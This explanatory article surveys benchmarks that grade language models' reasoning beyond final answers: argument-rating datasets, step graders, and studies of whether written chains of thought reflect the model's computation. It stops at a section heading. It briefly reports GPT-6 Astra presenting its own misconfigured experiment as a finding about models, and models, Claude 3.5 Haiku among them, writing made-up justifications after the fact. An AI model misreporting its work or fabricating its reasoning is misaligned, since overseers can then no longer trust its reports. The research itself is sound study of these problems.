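# Benchmarking reasoning quality in language models beyond final-answer accuracy

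## Why a correct final answer is not enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the usual scoring rule is final-answer accuracy, the share of questions on which a model's last answer matches an answer key. A model that matches the key on 150 of 200 mathematics questions scores 75%, regardless of the working it wrote before each answer.

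Final-answer accuracy is easy to compute, and everyone who applies the same key gets the same number. It also suits model training, since a program can compare many answers with a key and reward the matches. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) note in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, made rapid progress in fields where a program can check the result, such as coding and mathematics.

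A right answer can come from bad reasoning. A schoolchild who simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. The same method wrongly turns 13/34 into 1/4, but a grader who checks only the first answer would give full marks. Guessing can also produce right answers, and random answers score 40% on DTBench, a multiple-choice test of decision theory, according to the research institute Epoch AI.

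Cooper and colleagues' dataset has a subtler example. Philosophers since David Hume have doubted that anyone can derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. One text in the dataset claims to do it: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Two replies both conclude that the derivation fails. One mistakenly objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", when that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The other objects to the premise that all of her beliefs are true, which is implicitly a moral claim if her beliefs include moral ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, three expert raters gave the mistaken reply overall scores of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05, and the sound reply 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00. Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken reply 0.9.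 A test that recorded only the conclusions would have given both replies the same score.

How much a model's reasoning matters depends on what the user wants. Someone who needs one number and can check it may not care how the model found it, but someone who has to rely on the model for the next problem has good reason to care, because a shortcut that worked once may fail there. When a problem has a solution with identifiable steps, researchers can grade the steps as well as the answer. They can't do this for problems that have no answer key.

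### Questions without an answer key

Cooper and colleagues use the term "conceptual question" for, roughly, a question with two properties:

- Nobody has realistic access to the true answer, and there is no widely accepted method for settling the question.
- People can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments.

The second property excludes much that would otherwise qualify. For example, nobody will ever learn how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head the day he died, but there is little to argue about.

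Philosophers have disputed for more than two centuries whether utilitarianism is true, that is, whether the right act is always the one that produces the most well-being overall. No experiment or proof exists that both sides would accept as decisive, but they can still agree on a lot about the arguments. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Alice proposes utilitarianism and Bob objects that it runs into trouble when the amounts of well-being are infinite. If Alice had said that she was only talking about finite cases, Bob's objection would be nearly irrelevant, and both utilitarians and their opponents could see that.

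Cooper and colleagues offer this as a general pattern. They point out that few of the large debates in philosophy have ever ended, but the two sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important, and philosophy textbooks mostly teach arguments. This is suggestive, but a benchmark of rated arguments needs people to agree on how good an argument is, which is a stronger requirement than agreeing that it is important.

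A question's difficulty has no bearing on whether it is conceptual. Whether a given chemical compound causes cancer is not a conceptual question, because toxicologists broadly agree on what evidence would answer it, such as animal studies and records of people exposed to the compound at work, even though they may need many years to find the answer. Likewise, a mathematical conjecture can stay open for a century, but mathematicians will still agree that a proof would settle it.

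Which properties a voting rule should have is partly a mathematical question and partly a conceptual one. Mathematicians can prove whether a set of properties can be satisfied together. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more candidates, no rule for combining voters' rankings can satisfy all of a certain short list of attractive conditions. His theorem does not settle the conceptual questions of which conditions to give up and whether a formal condition captures what people mean by a "fair" election. A model could therefore do the proofs perfectly and still give bad advice about which rule to adopt. A lot of real research combines proof and conceptual judgment in this way.

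The definition has no sharp boundary, since "realistic access" and "widely accepted" are matters of degree. What it covers also changes over time. Whether matter consists of atoms was a philosophical question for some two thousand years before physicists and chemists found ways to test it.

### Four meanings of reasoning quality

If researchers cannot use the final answer as the measure, they need another one, and the term "reasoning quality" covers at least four candidates.

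Reasoning quality can mean that each line of a solution follows from the lines before it. The child who struck out the sixes fails by this standard despite getting the correct result. It can also mean judging arguments well, such as seeing that one reply to the Aunt Dahlia text is worthless and the other is devastating. Some researchers use it to mean that a model's answers are consistent with one another, whether or not any of them is true. In its narrowest use, it means competence in a theory of choice, such as being able to work out what a theory recommends in an unusual situation.

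*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of judgement, consistency and decision theory that a group from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and Anthropic released in August 2026. LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) contains 560 position texts, which state or argue for a view, and 1,461 critiques of them. A model does well if its ratings of the critiques resemble those of human experts. ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) measures whether a model's reported probabilities and preferences are logically consistent. For example, the model should never give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) has 407 multiple-choice questions, each with a correct answer, about situations where an agent's choice is evidence of what a predictor foresaw or of what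 a copy of the agent will do.

A model can have one of these abilities without the others. A model that was 99% sure the moon is made of cheese could be perfectly consistent, as long as it was at least as sure that the moon is made of something edible. A model might also know exactly what two rival theories of choice recommend but have poor judgement about the arguments for preferring one of them. Cooper and colleagues treat inconsistency as a good sign that people should not, by default, trust a model's reasoning on the questions concerned. Consistency alone is much weaker evidence that the reasoning is good.

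DTBench relies on final answers. Decision theorists disagree about its subject, but its 407 scored questions have uncontroversial answers.

### Work that is hard to check

Cooper and colleagues want these measurements so that developers can selectively improve how models reason about questions whose answers are hard to check. They think that once models can do the work of reducing AI risk as well as human experts, AI systems might produce far more of it than people could unaided. A lot would then depend on how early models become useful for that work, compared with how early they become dangerous. But much of the work can't be checked by experiment or proof, and models tend to be worse at such tasks because training needs plentiful data and reliable feedback. In a version of the announcement on the forum LessWrong, Cooper gives two reasons why the work is hard to check. Researchers have to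 reason about systems more capable than any human, for which there is no obvious class of past cases to generalise from. They may also have to get some things right the first time, with little room for trial and error.

Cooper says in the same post that fuller arguments for the plan are still to come. The plan could fail if skill at conceptual questions simply rises and falls with general capability, because then nobody could advance one without the other. The 2025 paper has evidence on both sides. The ranking of models by how well they judged critiques largely matched their general reputation, with newer and larger models on top, which suggests that the skill is not very separate from general capability. But extended "thinking" before the answer did not typically help the models of 2025 judge critiques, although it had helped a great deal in mathematics and code. Cooper and colleagues' best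 guess was that developers had trained thinking mainly on problems with checkable answers, and that the benefit did not carry over.

Cooper and colleagues support the claim that models are worse where checking is hard by citing the February to March 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR found that AI agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts. But the passage that Cooper and colleagues quote describes agents as "exceptionally strong" on problems where progress is easy to verify and an agent can easily try many approaches. METR based that contrast partly on its results from the MirrorCode benchmark and partly on publicly reported anecdotes, so it is not a controlled comparison. It also doesn't separate the effect of easy verification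 from that of many attempts. An agent that can make a thousand attempts may succeed with ordinary judgement, as long as it can find out which attempt worked.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI and graded the output by the standards they apply to employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that call for judgement. A final-answer test can miss failures like one GPT-6 Astra made while running a pilot experiment. It set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable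 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that six models, including the successors to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, still fell short of the employee standard.

Figures from OpenAI fit the pattern less well. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's estimate that its coding agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Engineers can test such code, so the second figure would probably be higher if checkability were all that mattered. Perhaps the tests are slow or expensive, and so not "cheap" in METR's sense, but that is a guess. Task length also seems to matter. Without human help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

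None of these comparisons isolates the effect of checkability, because open-ended tasks also tend to come with vaguer instructions, and developers probably have fewer good examples of them to train on. Models generally seem weaker where checking is hard, but apparently nobody has yet shown how much of that weakness is due to the lack of a check.

### The statistics behind the scores

When a benchmark has no answer key, its builders usually compare the model with people and describe the results using a few common statistical terms. In an invented example, an expert and a model each rate the same five critiques from 0 (worthless) to 1 (devastating).

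| Critique | Expert's rating | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| E | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. The common version, Pearson's, runs from −1 (one falls in exact proportion as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (both rise in exact proportion). The calculation uses each rating's distance from the average of its column, which is 0.5 in both columns. Multiplying the two distances for each critique and adding the products gives 0.08 + 0.08 + 0 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.32. The largest value this sum could have reached, given the spread of the two columns, is the square root of (sum of the expert's squared distances × sum of the model's squared distances), or √(0.4 × 0.4) = 0.4. The correlation is therefore 0.32/0.4 = 0.8. Epoch AI reports LMCA scores as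 this kind of correlation multiplied by 100, so this model would get 80.

Correlation ignores uniform generosity. If the model had rated every critique 0.1 higher, the result would still be 0.8.

Five critiques are very few, and another five might have given quite a different result. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the method for calculating it were repeated on many fresh samples, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true value. By the standard approximation, a correlation of 0.8 has an interval from about −0.28 to 0.99 with five critiques, which is too wide to be of much use, and from about 0.77 to 0.83 with 500.

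Confidence intervals matter when people read rankings. In the 2025 tests of thinking, Claude Sonnet 4 had an average error of 0.098 without thinking and 0.112 with it, compared with 0.173 for random rating. The higher error with thinking could easily be due to chance, because the gap is only 0.014 and Cooper and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of 0.016 and 0.021 for the two figures.

A measure is reliable if it gives much the same result when repeated. If the expert in the table rated the critiques again next month and swapped A with E, the ratings would be unreliable, and we could not expect any model to match them. Agreement between different experts is a related check. For example, four of the LMCA raters gave similar overall scores (0.35, 0.35, 0.27 and 0.29) to one critique of an argument for approval voting, a system in which voters may back as many candidates as they like.

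A measure is valid if it captures what its builders want it to capture, and a reliable measure can still be invalid. Suppose the critiques in the table get longer from A to E. A program that only counted words could then get a high correlation with the expert every time without understanding a single argument. LMCA faces a similar danger. Cooper and colleagues warned in 2025 that the long critiques they had written themselves were almost always strong and that model-written ones were disproportionately weak, so a model might score well by recognising the style.

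*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment relevant to this worry. Researchers gave a model simple extra training in rating critiques, and its ratings improved, mostly because it got better at spotting low-quality critiques, many of them written by models. Learning to recognise style would produce roughly this pattern, but it cannot explain the whole improvement, because the trained model still did better than the untrained one when the researchers had the critiques rewritten.

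## Grading the steps of a solution

Researchers call the working that a model writes before its answer a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. A grader can split the trace into steps and mark each one.

### Validity and redundancy

Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, introduced ReasonEval, which grades the steps of a solution on validity and redundancy. A step is valid if it contains no mistake in calculation or logic, and redundant if it is valid but does nothing to solve the problem.

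The grader is a language model. For each step, it estimates the probability that the step is positive (correct and useful), neutral (correct but no progress) or negative (incorrect). A step's validity is the probability that it is positive or neutral, and its redundancy is the probability that it is neutral. A solution's validity is the lowest validity among its steps, and its redundancy is the highest redundancy among them.

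Suppose Tom buys 2 packs of 2 pens each, and 3 single pens. How many pens does he have? The solution below reaches the right answer, 7. Both the solution and the probabilities are invented.

| Step | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Validity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tom buys some packs and some single pens. | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 2. There are 2 packs and 2 pens in each, so the packs hold 2 + 2 = 4 pens. | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
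| 3. Adding the single pens gives 4 + 3 = 7. | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Step 2 adds when it should multiply. The mistake doesn't change the result here because 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 both equal 4, but with 3 pens in each pack the same method would give 5 instead of 6. The solution's validity is 0.10 and its redundancy is 0.75. Averaging the step scores would have raised validity to 0.67 and made the mistake harder to see. Xia and colleagues found that taking the worst step's score worked much better than averaging.

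Step 3 gets a good mark because the 4 it uses happens to be right. Graders also need a convention for marking a step that carries a wrong number forward. In an example from the grading instructions in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), a solution calculates 15% of 80 as 120 and then states 120 as its answer, and both steps get the lowest validity mark.

Xia and colleagues trained their graders on about 800,000 human labels for steps in GPT-4's solutions. To test the graders, they had undergraduates with a solid mathematical background label 159 solutions by other models. All 159 had the right final answer, but 83 contained an incorrect step. The best grader scored 79.6 out of 100 at identifying these 83 on F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms. GPT-4 scored 73.2 when simply asked to do the same task. Redundant steps were harder to detect, and no grader scored above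 61.6 on a separate set of 300 solutions, probably because people themselves find it unclear when a step is unnecessary.

Xia and colleagues used the best grader to estimate how often solutions with right answers contain a wrong step. One version of WizardMath, a mathematics model of the time, solved 31.0% of a set of competition problems, and another solved 18.7%. For both, about one in six solutions with right answers contained a wrong step, so the more accurate model's working was no more reliable by this measure. The models are long out of date, but the method is still in use. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026), for example, uses a ReasonEval grader to check whether a model trained to write shorter solutions still writes valid ones.

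### Graders and human checks

A model can write many different solutions to one problem, and software built on it often acts on the one the model is most confident in. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore graded only confident solutions in *Filtered Reasoning Score*. They sampled 16 solutions to every problem in six benchmarks from each of nine small open models. As a model writes, it assigns a probability to each word or part of a word. They measured the model's confidence in a solution by averaging the lowest tenth of these probabilities, and kept the most confident 10% of solutions for each model on each benchmark.

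OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then graded 50 traces, chosen at random from those kept, from 1 to 5 on four criteria: faithfulness (internally consistent, no hidden shortcuts), coherence (each step follows smoothly), utility (each step contributes) and factuality (the claims fit the problem). The Filtered Reasoning Score is the average of these grades, rescaled to 0 to 100. The first three criteria are strongly correlated, so in practice the score has two components rather than four.

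One example trace scored 2 on every criterion, or 25 out of 100. The task was to add 11 to the greatest common factor of 6432 and 132. The model first took the factor to be 4, then found 12 by another method, wrote that it was confused, checked twice more and gave the right answer, 23. Some readers would give the model credit for catching its own mistake.

To check GPT-4o-mini's grading, Pathak and colleagues had ten people grade 500 traces without seeing its marks. The two sets of marks were within one point of each other 78% of the time, but two graders choosing marks at random would be that close 52% of the time. The rank correlation, which compares the order of the marks, is more informative and was 0.73. Only one person graded each trace, so we can't tell how closely people would have agreed with one another. GPT-4o-mini and the people all saw the correct final answer, so their marks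 for reasoning may partly reflect whether the trace's answer was correct.

*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReasoningMath-Plus, a benchmark of 150 problems. Each problem comes with a human-written skeleton, a list of 2 to 10 intermediate claims that a correct solution has to establish. Google's Gemini 3 Pro compares a model's solution with the skeleton, allowing for paraphrase, and marks each step valid or invalid. The share of valid steps gives a score out of 10. A formula then deducts up to 5 points for the first error, with more deducted the earlier it occurs, and up to 3 points if the number of steps is far from a reference length.

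The length deduction is severe. For a solution that is too long, it is 4 × r × e^r, capped at 3, where r is the relative difference in length from the reference. If a solution has eight steps and the reference has five, r is 0.6 and the formula gives 4.4, which is cut to 3. The solution would then score 7 out of 10 even if every step were valid. This seems inconsistent with Zheng and colleagues' assurance that the skeleton does not prescribe how a model should write.

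Three people with degrees in mathematics or related fields also scored solutions, and Gemini's scores correlated with their average at 0.64. Gemini agreed with them more closely when it saw only the problem and the right answer, even though the human graders also used the skeleton, which accounted for up to 7 of their 10 points. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61 without the skeleton and 0.44 with it. Zheng and colleagues suspect that Gemini was more likely to accept a valid approach the skeleton's author had not thought of when it graded without the skeleton. The 3 points that human graders gave for a right final answer may also have contributed to the difference.

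Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, leave the grading to automatic formulas and small language-processing models. Their framework, RQEval, has six dimensions:

- Correctness is final-answer accuracy.
- Consistency is how often three attempts at the same question give the same answer. (Whether answers to separate questions fit together is a different matter.)
- Robustness is how often a model that got a question right still does so after a rewording.
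- Efficiency sets correctness against the length of the response.
- Stability is how similar the text of the three attempts is.
- Local logical coherence is how rarely a sentence contradicts the one before it, according to a small classifier model.

Human annotators checked that the rewordings kept the meaning of the questions. For coherence, Şenol and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores of this type had a correlation of at most 0.45 with human judgement. The solution to the pen problem shows one weakness of these scores. No sentence in it contradicts the one before, so it should get full marks for coherence, as a one-sentence answer does automatically.

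### How far the rankings change

Grading the steps adds little to a comparison of models if it only reproduces the ranking by accuracy, and in RQEval it nearly did. Şenol and colleagues tested seven models, none near the frontier of 2026, on 975 questions. The average of the six dimensions ranked the models in the same order as accuracy did. Only one of the seven weightings they tried changed the order. That weighting, meant for small devices, put half the weight on efficiency and swapped two pairs of models whose scores differed by 0.005 and 0.001.

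An earlier version of the analysis had shown substantial reversals, but most disappeared when Şenol and colleagues corrected two scoring faults. The program had accepted "D" as a model's choice if the letter occurred in a word such as "drastic", and it had counted two wordings of the same answer as inconsistent. Faults like these can therefore produce a gap between reasoning quality and accuracy.

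Coherence was the only dimension with no detectable relation to the others. Its correlation with correctness across 28 combinations of model and benchmark was −0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.44 to 0.29). Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, was the least accurate of the seven models and the most coherent. Şenol and colleagues conclude that coherence provides information that accuracy doesn't. But a very noisy measure would also be unrelated to accuracy, and a measure that favours short answers might be too.

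The Filtered Reasoning Score changes the ranking of models much more. The table shows four of the nine models, with averages over the six benchmarks. The middle column is final-answer accuracy on the same most confident tenth of traces used to compute the score.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy on confident traces (%) | Filtered Reasoning Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5 | 64.5 | 68.1 |
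| Phi-4-Reasoning | 68.9 | 79.3 | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 68.2 | 77.1 | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 42.9 | 70.2 | 79.9 |

Qwen2.5-7B falls from first place by ordinary accuracy to seventh by the new score, while the smaller DeepSeek model rises from eighth to second. Much of this change seems to come from the choice of traces, although Pathak and colleagues present it as a difference that accuracy does not show. On the confident traces, plain accuracy already ranks the smaller DeepSeek model third and Qwen2.5-7B sixth.

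Phi-4-Reasoning is a better example of what grading the text adds. It is the most accurate of the nine models on confident traces but ranks only sixth by the Filtered Reasoning Score. Its confident traces often solve the problem briefly and then repeat themselves at length, which also inflates the measure of confidence. The repetition is bad writing, but it does not make the answer less trustworthy.

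In ReasoningMath-Plus, 996 solutions had the right final answer, but 66 of them (6.6%) scored 3 or less for their steps. Zheng and colleagues call these "lucky guesses". The length deduction alone cannot lower a score below 7, so Gemini must have rejected at least one step in each of the 66. Some of those steps may have been part of valid routes missing from the skeleton.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

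The main objection to all these methods is that the text they grade may not show how the model got its answer. The model could compute an answer in its activations, the large arrays of numbers it computes with, and write a justification afterwards.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by taking correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, making one step wrong, deleting everything after it and having the model continue. On grade-school mathematics, 94.5% of the continuations reached the right answer despite the wrong step, and only 3.9% followed it to a wrong answer. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, 40.9% followed it. The kind of tampering differed between the two sets, so Jia and Mu also compared results for the same kind. When they altered numbers in solutions to the harder set's multi-step arithmetic problems, 64.5% of continuations went wrong.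 The written steps apparently matter more when the problem is hard for the model.

If a model like Gemma had written the solution to the pen problem, it might have got 4 by multiplying but written "2 + 2". The validity score of 0.10 would then be accurate for the text but not for how the model reached its answer.

Larger models show a similar pattern. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B with probes, simple programs that read information from a model's activations. The probes could identify the final answer far earlier than a monitor reading the text could, especially on easy recall questions. On difficult science questions, the paper found what it calls genuine reasoning. Passages where a model changed course were also not just for show, since they occurred almost only in responses where the probes showed a large shift in belief.

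Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how models decide whether to use a software tool. They could sometimes read the decision from the activations before the model had written any reasoning. When they altered the activations, the model's behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) recounts how Anthropic researchers had earlier traced cases where Claude 3.5 Haiku made up plausible working to support an answer it had been given.

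In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether model judges can tell which steps of a solution affect its outcome. They measured how much each step changed the chance that a model would reach its eventual answer by having it continue 50 times from each point in the solution. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark changed nothing, while the second led it to a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. Model judges that read only the text were poor at telling such steps apart. A specially trained judge did fairly well on solutions with wrong answers but remained far from the achievable level on solutions with right answers, where grading the steps is supposed to provide information that the answer key doesn't.

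The judges' marks for validity can still be right, because a step can be correct and necessary to the argument even if the model would have reached the same answer without writing it.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) presents a theorem about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Once the chain of thought ends, a transformer has too little computation left for further multi-step work. On problems that need many steps in sequence, the model must therefore do some of the work through the written chain. The theorem does not show that the model uses the written steps in the way their wording suggests.

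The more general reply is that a trace can be graded as an argument, whatever produced it. A referee judges a mathematical proof without asking how the author found it. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) apply this view to language models' proofs, which they think should be clear, insightful and useful to the reader as well as correct. A pupil who learns from the pen solution will learn a bad method, however the model arrived at 7.

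I think this reply succeeds, but it narrows what the grades mean.

A high grade is evidence that the text is a good argument, but it takes further evidence to show that the model will do well on the next problem. Pathak and colleagues found a modest correlation, about 0.42 across only nine models, between a model's Filtered Reasoning Score on one benchmark and its accuracy on the others. Their "faithfulness" criterion does not address the dispute over whether the text matches the model's computation, because it concerns whether the text is consistent with itself.

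### Problems with known solutions

Grading a trace as an argument still requires someone to know which steps are correct. The people who labelled ReasonEval's training data could recognise algebra mistakes. The author of a skeleton must already have solved the problem. GPT-4o-mini was given the answer key, and model judges also have biases. In RQEval, correctness, robustness and efficiency all depend on the key. Coherence does not, but it detects only contradictions between neighbouring sentences.

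This kind of knowledge is rarely available for conceptual questions. If an argument for utilitarianism assumes that well-being can be added up across people, some philosophers will call the step invalid and others obvious, so nobody can write a skeleton for the argument that both sides would accept.

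## How experts rate the quality of an argument

People who disagree about utilitarianism can still compare the arguments about it. A benchmark for conceptual questions can therefore measure an argument's quality, meaning how well it supports its conclusion. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, as in "Paris is in France because croissants are delicious". Quality also differs from persuasiveness, which is how much an argument changes people's minds.

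Persuasiveness depends on the audience. Simpson and Gurevych (2018), in *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning*, cite experiments in which readers' personalities and earlier opinions affected how persuasive an argument was, and others in which the order of arguments in a discussion mattered. The same speech could persuade one audience and annoy another, even though its premises support its conclusion equally well in both cases. Researchers can measure persuasiveness fairly directly by asking people for their opinions before and after, but to measure quality, someone has to judge the argument.

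Persuasiveness and quality overlap. Simpson and Gurevych cite a finding that people's judgments about which of two arguments is more convincing correlate with ratings based on theories of good argument.

*Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2023) found that arguments judged to be better justified tend to support more accurate answers. Teams had written 279 arguments for their answers to problems with known solutions, such as syllogisms, probability puzzles and working out where a photograph was taken. Raters read two arguments about the same problem and chose the better justified one. When one team's answer was more accurate than the other's, novices recruited online chose that team's argument 62.2% of the time and experts who had taught logic or critical thinking chose it 74.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected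 by chance.

The experts preferred the argument for the less accurate answer about a quarter of the time. They may have been right to do so, because a team can reason well and still make a mistake at the end. But raters could try to solve the problems themselves, and some may have picked the argument whose answer they believed. Raters of conceptual arguments face a similar temptation to reward conclusions they agree with.

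### Earlier datasets

Ivan Habernal and Iryna Gurevych released an early dataset of this kind in 2016. Paid online workers compared about 16,000 pairs of arguments from web debates and chose the more convincing one in each pair. Both arguments in a pair took the same side on the same topic, so workers could not just choose the side they supported. In a follow-up paper, *What makes a convincing argument?*, they collected 26,000 written explanations of such choices, covering 9,111 pairs.

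IBM's Project Debater, which built a system to argue against human debaters, produced several more datasets around 2020. According to *Measuring Quality of General Reasoning* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2022), annotators in this field have had to answer different questions, such as which argument is more convincing, which contains stronger evidence, or which one more people would adopt. The last question requires a prediction about other people. The question about convincingness can also mean different things. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) asked annotators which text "you find more convincing", a question about the reader's own reaction.

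Cooper and colleagues object that the arguments in the IBM datasets are only one or two sentences long and therefore fairly shallow. Each also has just one rating, or one comparison with another argument, which doesn't show what is good or bad about it.

Other researchers had already split quality into parts. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, sorted the criteria from theories of argument into three groups:

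- Logical quality depends on whether the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it.
- Rhetorical quality is an argument's ability to persuade its audience, for example through clear wording, emotional appeal and a credible speaker.
- Dialectical quality is how much the argument helps to resolve a disagreement, for example by answering objections.

In this scheme, persuasiveness is one part of an argument's quality. A stirring speech with a missing premise would score high on rhetorical quality but low on logical quality.

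### Scoring one argument or comparing two

Raters can score each argument separately or choose the better of two. Wachsmuth's lecture slides, *Assessment of the Quality of Argumentation*, illustrate the difference with two arguments against the death penalty. One points out that courts make mistakes and nobody can undo an execution. The other claims that people never act freely and so should not be punished for even the most horrific crimes. Deciding that the first argument is better is easier than deciding whether it deserves 3 or 4 out of 5.

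Comparisons are also quick. In the 2022 paper by Marcoci and colleagues, the median comparison took novices about 9 seconds and experts about 14, although they had usually read both arguments already in earlier pairs. But the number of pairs grows quickly as arguments are added. With 149 arguments spread over nine problems, the experts needed 1,162 comparisons to cover every pair on the same problem. A comparison also records only an overall preference, even if one argument has better premises and the other is clearer.

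To turn comparisons into scores, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every argument a positive number, its strength γ (gamma), and assumes that raters prefer argument i to argument j with probability

γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

If one argument has a strength of 3 and another a strength of 1, raters should prefer the stronger one 3/(3 + 1) = 75% of the time. A program searches for the strengths that best fit all the recorded choices. The strengths are relative, so the top-ranked argument can still be a bad one.

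*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) used this method to test 12 models with downloadable weights, none of them close to the most capable models of 2026. The models compared 13,952 pairs drawn from 1,271 short arguments on 20 debate topics. For each of the three kinds of quality, they chose argument A, argument B or a tie, and the study compared their choices with those of crowd workers.

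The best model, Meta's Llama-70B with three examples in the prompt, made the same choice as the crowd worker 53% of the time. Random choices matched 36% of the time, and always answering "A" matched 47%. Ocampo and colleagues describe Llama's agreement as moderate because its kappa was 0.493. But they also report a kappa of 0.29 for random choices, which should be close to 0 by the usual formula. By that formula, Llama's kappa would be only about 0.2 if it chose A, B and ties about as often as the crowd workers did.

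The rankings are somewhat better evidence that the model picked up something about quality. Llama's Bradley–Terry scores correlated at 0.47 with those from the crowd workers' choices, compared with 0.10 for always answering "A". Since only one person judged each pair, we don't know how closely a second person would have agreed with the first.

Llama's agreement with the crowd workers was almost identical for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality: 53.0%, 52.8% and 53.0%. Ocampo and colleagues conclude that no dimension was harder to judge than the others. The model may instead have made much the same general judgement each time, whatever the prompt asked about. The researchers acknowledge that the prompt did not tell models to ignore the other two dimensions.

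### The seven ratings in LMCA

LMCA's raters score each critique separately, from 0 to 1, on seven dimensions. Rhetorical appeal is not one of them.

- Centrality is how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength is how far the critique actually refutes those claims.
- Correctness is the share of the critique that is true, including any parts that are irrelevant to the position.
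- Clarity is how precisely a careful reader can work out what the critique means. A dense but rigorous proof can get full marks.
- Dead weight is the share of the text that neither argues nor clarifies. Complaining about ignored "nuanced complexities" without naming any is dead weight, but a bad argument is not.
- Single issue is 1 if the critique makes one point and 0 if it makes several independent ones. It describes the critique and is not a measure of quality.
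- Overall is the rater's judgement of the critique, all things considered.

The two replies to the Aunt Dahlia text show why the dimensions are useful. The mistaken reply attacks premise 1, that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and the sound one attacks premise 2, that all of her beliefs are true. The table gives the three experts' ratings of both replies and Claude Opus 4's ratings of the mistaken one. Every rating for dead weight was 0, and every rating for single issue was 1.

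| Dimension | Mistaken reply: experts | Mistaken reply: Claude Opus 4 | Sound reply: experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.90, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

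Premise 1 can be true even if Bertie has no moral duties, just as "Tom believes that the earth is flat" can be true even though the earth is round. The mistaken reply sounds right because premise 1 contains the word "ought". The reply still gets full marks for centrality, because the derivation would fail if premise 1 were a moral claim.

The sound reply works because the conclusion follows only if premise 2 covers Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs. The premise then implies that people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do, which is itself a moral claim.

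Claude Opus 4 explained its high rating of the mistaken reply by writing that premise 1 "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content". Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without much thought. They found that a few examples in the prompt could make models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

### Why raters multiply centrality by strength

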